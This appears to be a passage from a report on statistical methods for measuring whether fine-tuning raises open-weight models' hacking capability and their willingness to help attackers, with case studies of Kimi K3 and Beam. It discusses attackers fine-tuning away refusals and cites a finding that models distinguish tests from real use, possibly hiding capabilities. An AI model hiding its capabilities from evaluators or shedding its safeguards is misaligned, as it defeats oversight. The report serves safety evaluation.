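Here the margin is 13.5 points, so the interval runs from −3.5 to +23.5 points. The test shows no clear increase, but it can't exclude a large one. Reporting only "no significant change" would be accurate, but many readers would conclude that training was harmless.

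This margin can't be calculated from total scores alone. If the model had gained 14 tasks and lost 10, its totals would be the same, but the margin would be 24 points. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated the two scores as separate samples would get a margin of 21 points in either case. Publishing the result of every task takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate the margin correctly.

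The formula is unreliable when very few tasks change. With four gains and no losses, it gives an interval entirely above zero, although the exact p-value is 0.125. The exact test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless at least six tasks change, and if only six change, they must all change in the same direction.

Total scores are sometimes enough to show that a gain is unlikely to be chance. In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the 32B model solved 71 of 323 tasks before training and 103 afterwards. The confidence interval for the gain is widest if the model solved none of the original 71 tasks after training, and even then it runs from 2 to 18 percentage points. The gain is therefore unlikely to be luck in the individual attempts or the choice of tasks.

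### Variation between rollouts, tasks and training runs

Variation between rollouts is only one source of uncertainty. Training may help with some tasks and not others, so a different set of tasks would give a different average. Training itself also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two copies of a model trained on the same data can end up with different skills. The variance of the measured change is roughly the sum of these effects:

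Variance ≈ T/r + V/n + R/(n × k)

T is the variance between training runs, V is the variance of the true effect across tasks, and R is the random variation in single rollouts. The evaluator trains r copies of the model and runs k rollouts of each of n tasks before and after training.

To see what each precaution achieves, suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 4 points (T = 0.0016), V is 0.04 and R is 0.16. These values of V and R give about as much noise as in the 40-task example.

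| Training runs | Tasks | Rollouts per task | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | ±16 points |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 400 | 10 | ±8 points |
| 3 | 400 | 10 | ±5 points |

By the third row, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having trained the model only once. More testing can't reduce it. Repeating the safety test five times, as ElZemity and colleagues did with garak, reduces only the uncertainty from variation between rollouts.

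The number of training runs needed depends on the claim. A company about to deploy one trained copy needs only the run that produced it, because its customers will use only that copy. Anyone who claims that a dataset improves hacking skill or weakens refusals needs several training runs, along with control runs on unrelated data.

With repeated rollouts, the evaluator should calculate each task's success rate before and after training, then treat each task's difference as one observation. A common mistake is to count 40 tasks with ten rollouts each as 400 separate tasks. Under the same assumptions, and leaving aside variation between training runs, this would give a margin of 4 points instead of the correct 7. Results on challenges from the same competition can also be correlated, so resampling whole competitions is a safer way to calculate the interval.

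### Setting the largest acceptable increase

A security team that wants a better model needs the whole interval for the measured change to lie above zero. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the interval's upper end to be below the largest increase they would accept, and should set that limit before the test, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that the result meets.

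The limit should be based on what an increase would mean in practice. For example, Moonshot removed cyber material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered its exploitation score by 9.5 points. On that test, a limit of 10 points would allow fine-tuning that reversed the entire reduction.

The number of tasks then follows from the limit (m) and the share of tasks whose outcome is likely to change (q):

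n ≈ 7.85 × q / m²

This gives an 80% chance that the 95% interval will fall below the limit if training changed nothing. If results change on a fifth of the tasks, ruling out a rise of more than 10 points takes 157 tasks, and ruling out more than 5 points takes 628. If training really added 2 points, ruling out more than 5 would take about 1,740 tasks. The table applies the formula to existing tests, with one rollout per task and a single trained copy.

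| Test | Tasks | Smallest limit it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | 20 points |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | 70 | 15 points |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | 9 points |
| The tests used for CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero | 323 | 7 points |
| CyberGym, without the 200 development tasks | 1,307 | 3.5 points |

Ten rollouts of each task would lower Cybench's figure to about 10 points under the earlier assumptions, but Cybench would still be a poor basis for claiming that fine-tuning left a model's hacking ability unchanged.

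### Reading capability and willingness together

Refusals can be compared the same way, by giving both models the same malicious requests and counting the requests where the answer changed. Each measure needs its own limit. A measure has gone up if its interval lies above zero by enough to matter, and it has not gone up if the interval's upper end lies below the limit. Any other result is unresolved, including the 40-task example with a limit of 10 points. When both measures are resolved, there are four possible results.

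| | Willingness not up | Willingness up |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability not up** | No important change within the limits of the test | The model's existing skills have become easier to misuse. The danger depends on how capable it already was. |
| **Capability up** | The usual aim of a defensive team. With open weights, its refusals offer little protection for the new skill. | The model is more skilled and readier to help. This is the most serious result. |

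If willingness rises, the false refusal rate, or d′, helps show whether the model has become more permissive in general or worse at recognising attacks. A finding that capability did not rise is valid only if the model tried. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities.

Combining the two measures into one score loses this information. One natural combined score is the share of offensive requests for which the model provides a working attack, which equals capability multiplied by willingness if the two are independent. Here are three hypothetical models fine-tuned from the same starting model.

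| Model | Capability | Willingness | Combined score | Combined score once refusals are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model A | 40% | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned model B | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Fine-tuned model C | 40% | 25% | 10% | 40% |

A and B have the same combined score, but of the two, only A can do anything new. C appears unchanged because its extra refusals cancel out its extra skill. If the developer released C's weights, an attacker could easily remove those refusals and have a model twice as capable as the original. A company that keeps the weights on its own machines has more reason to worry about B.

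### Thresholds and marginal risk

Even a clear rise in capability doesn't settle whether a model is too dangerous to release. One approach is to set an absolute threshold, a level of capability that would be unacceptable regardless of what other models can do. OpenAI's "High" level is one such threshold, and the company judged gpt-oss partly by comparing it with o3, which was known to be below that level.

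CTFs and cyber ranges can give stronger evidence that a model is below such a threshold than that it is above. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that does badly on them lacks skills it would need for autonomous attacks, but one that does well may still fall short of "High". They expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks in their operations, and a model's usefulness for that is much harder to test than its ability to recover a flag.

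The other approach is to estimate marginal risk, which is how much a model adds to what attackers can already do with available models. Wallace and colleagues gave this more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier models, because a developer can do little about misuse once the weights are public. This is reasonable, since withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one.

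A fair estimate of how much a new model adds has to treat every model the same way. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss for their biology tests but not the open-weight models they compared it with. They acknowledge that this underestimates the other models' worst-case capabilities, which makes gpt-oss appear to add more than it does. Testing a new model without fine-tuning against older models that attackers have already modified would make the new model appear to add less than it does.

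Cost also matters, because a cheaper model can add risk without scoring higher. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that small increases can add up. If each developer may release a model up to 5 points better than the best one available, six releases can add 30 points without breaking the rule, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A developer can avoid this by comparing its model with the best one available on a fixed date, such as the start of the year, and by keeping an absolute threshold that doesn't move when competitors release something stronger.

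### How far open models trail on cyber tasks

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models matters for both approaches because it shows what attackers can already download and how long defenders have before models as capable as today's best closed ones are available without safeguards.

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap isn't a confidence interval, because its two ends come from different kinds of test. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

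The gap therefore seems to have narrowed, but the tests are too small to measure it precisely. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level, so each accounts for 12.5 points of the expert score. AISI also cautions that the result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

A gap of a few months can be a large difference in skill when closed models are improving quickly. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, yet significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. Using a different method, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a similar gap for its successor, GLM-5.3, placing it six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index built by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that the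 gap in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026, so open models seem to trail further on cyber tasks.

These comparisons also let a fine-tuning study express its gains in months of frontier progress. If fine-tuning moves an open model from matching one closed model to matching another released three months later, the gain is about three months.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

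In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The benchmark measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a complete exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models is too large to be chance. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage, running the attacker's own code, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 (49%). Kimi K3's result is compatible with a true success rate of up to only about 9%. Its 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain with so few tasks. The lead is more convincing because Kimi K3 also got further on the cyber range The Last Ones, where it reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

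Kimi K3 completed that range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. On completions alone, the p-value is about 0.06 against the model with six and 0.02 against the model with seven, so average steps are more informative here. All of these attempts were on one network, so they measure variation between rollouts but not between tasks, and more of them wouldn't show how the models compare on other networks.

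UK AISI and CAISI call their assessment of Kimi K3 preliminary. The way the model was hosted limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so its confidence interval is wider than those of the other models.

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, point out that the testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't compare Kimi K3 with those models as the public can use them. This is the right method for comparing capability, but marginal risk depends on what an attacker could otherwise use, which may be a closed model that blocks many requests. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, so it may help such an attacker more than its ranking suggests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, so others can also fine-tune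 the model.

Kimi K3 came about a month after GLM-5.2 and scored roughly 8 points higher on ExploitBench. Seven gains of that size would take an open-weight model past the leading US models of July, even if each gain over the previous model looked modest.

### Beam's "Limited" rating

*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a release decision based on marginal risk. Reflection's Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company rated the model's cyber risk "Limited", meaning that it does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

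The main evidence is a set of 50 private CTF challenges from Irregular, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but did not solve the only expert one. It solved the second-most hard challenges, of which there were 14 and no model solved more than six. Its total is probably in the low or mid 20s, while the two best models solved 31.

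The cyber section gives no confidence intervals and mentions no repeat runs, although Reflection ran each automated biology benchmark three times. If two models get different results on a fifth of the challenges, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 12 points, or six challenges. That is too wide to rank a model that solved 30 challenges against one that solved 31. The results are probably still precise enough to show that Beam, as tested, is not well ahead of the best open-weight models, which is the comparison that matters most for the rating.

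The evidence is weaker on what Beam could do after modification. Reflection used its own general-purpose scaffold and accepts that a better one could raise the score materially. Beam also missed five easy challenges, while most other models solved all or nearly all of that tier, yet it did comparatively well on hard ones. This suggests that something other than security skill held it back.

The cyber section also reports no test of a version fine-tuned for attacks. Such a test would be especially useful because Reflection says it kept exploit collections, malware code and similar material out of the training data, and an attacker could try to put that knowledge back through fine-tuning. It isn't clear how thorough the filtering was, since the account of pre-training describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

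Reflection scores willingness separately, which avoids the problem with combined scores. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over 15 kinds of harm. It refused or redirected over 80% of harmful requests of every kind, including cyber offence. These rates describe the released model and are a poor guide to how it would behave after fine-tuning.

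Reflection's definition of "Critical" risk is also relative. A model is "Critical" only if it contributes decisively to a severe attack, or to a broad advantage for attackers, in a way that was not possible with an already released open model or a frontier model without robust safeguards. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the second model to reach a catastrophic level of capability, because the first would already be available. An absolute threshold would avoid this extreme case of the problem of small steps.

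### What to report

A reader can check most of these points only if the study reports them. Failed runs are the easiest to leave out, and omitting them can change the result. In one of Beam's biology tests, two of 30 attempts ran out of time after the model repeatedly misused its tools. Reflection excluded both and reported a success rate of 82% (23 of 28). Counting them as failures would give 77% (23 of 30). Either rule is defensible if the evaluator sets it in advance and applies it to every model, but excluding crashes could make a fine-tuned model that crashes more often appear to improve.

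Evaluators should also name the main comparison before testing. If they check ten separate categories at the usual 5% level and nothing has changed, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

The template below fits on a page. The last column fills it in for an invented study based on the 40-task example.

| Item | What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
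| Data | Sources, dates, number of distinct tasks, share of offensive material, overlap checks | 500 trajectories from 210 CTF challenges, 2019–2024; no shared competitions with the test |
| Training | Exact starting model, method, learning rate, steps, number of runs, controls | 14B instruction-tuned model; LoRA; 300 steps; one run; one control on mathematics |
| Settings | Scaffold, tools, prompts, budgets, rollouts per task, judge and its error rates | Same scaffold for both models; 60 turns; one rollout per task; two experts labelled the replies |
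| Scores | Capability, refusals and false refusals, with gains and losses | Capability: 14 to 18 of 40, six gained and two lost. Malicious requests refused: 180 to 150 of 200, two gained and 32 lost. Legitimate requests refused: 20 to 16 of 200, three gained and seven lost. |
| Intervals | Interval for each change, the limit set in advance, and the verdict | Capability: −3.5 to +23.5 points, limit 10, unresolved. Willingness: +9.7 to +20.3 points, limit 5, up. |
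| Failed runs | Crashes, timeouts, refusals and abandoned training runs, and how each was counted | Two timeouts before and three after, all counted as failures; one training run abandoned |
| Limits | What the test could not detect, and which models or attackers it leaves out | Too few tasks to exclude a large gain; no cyber range; no other open-weight model tested |
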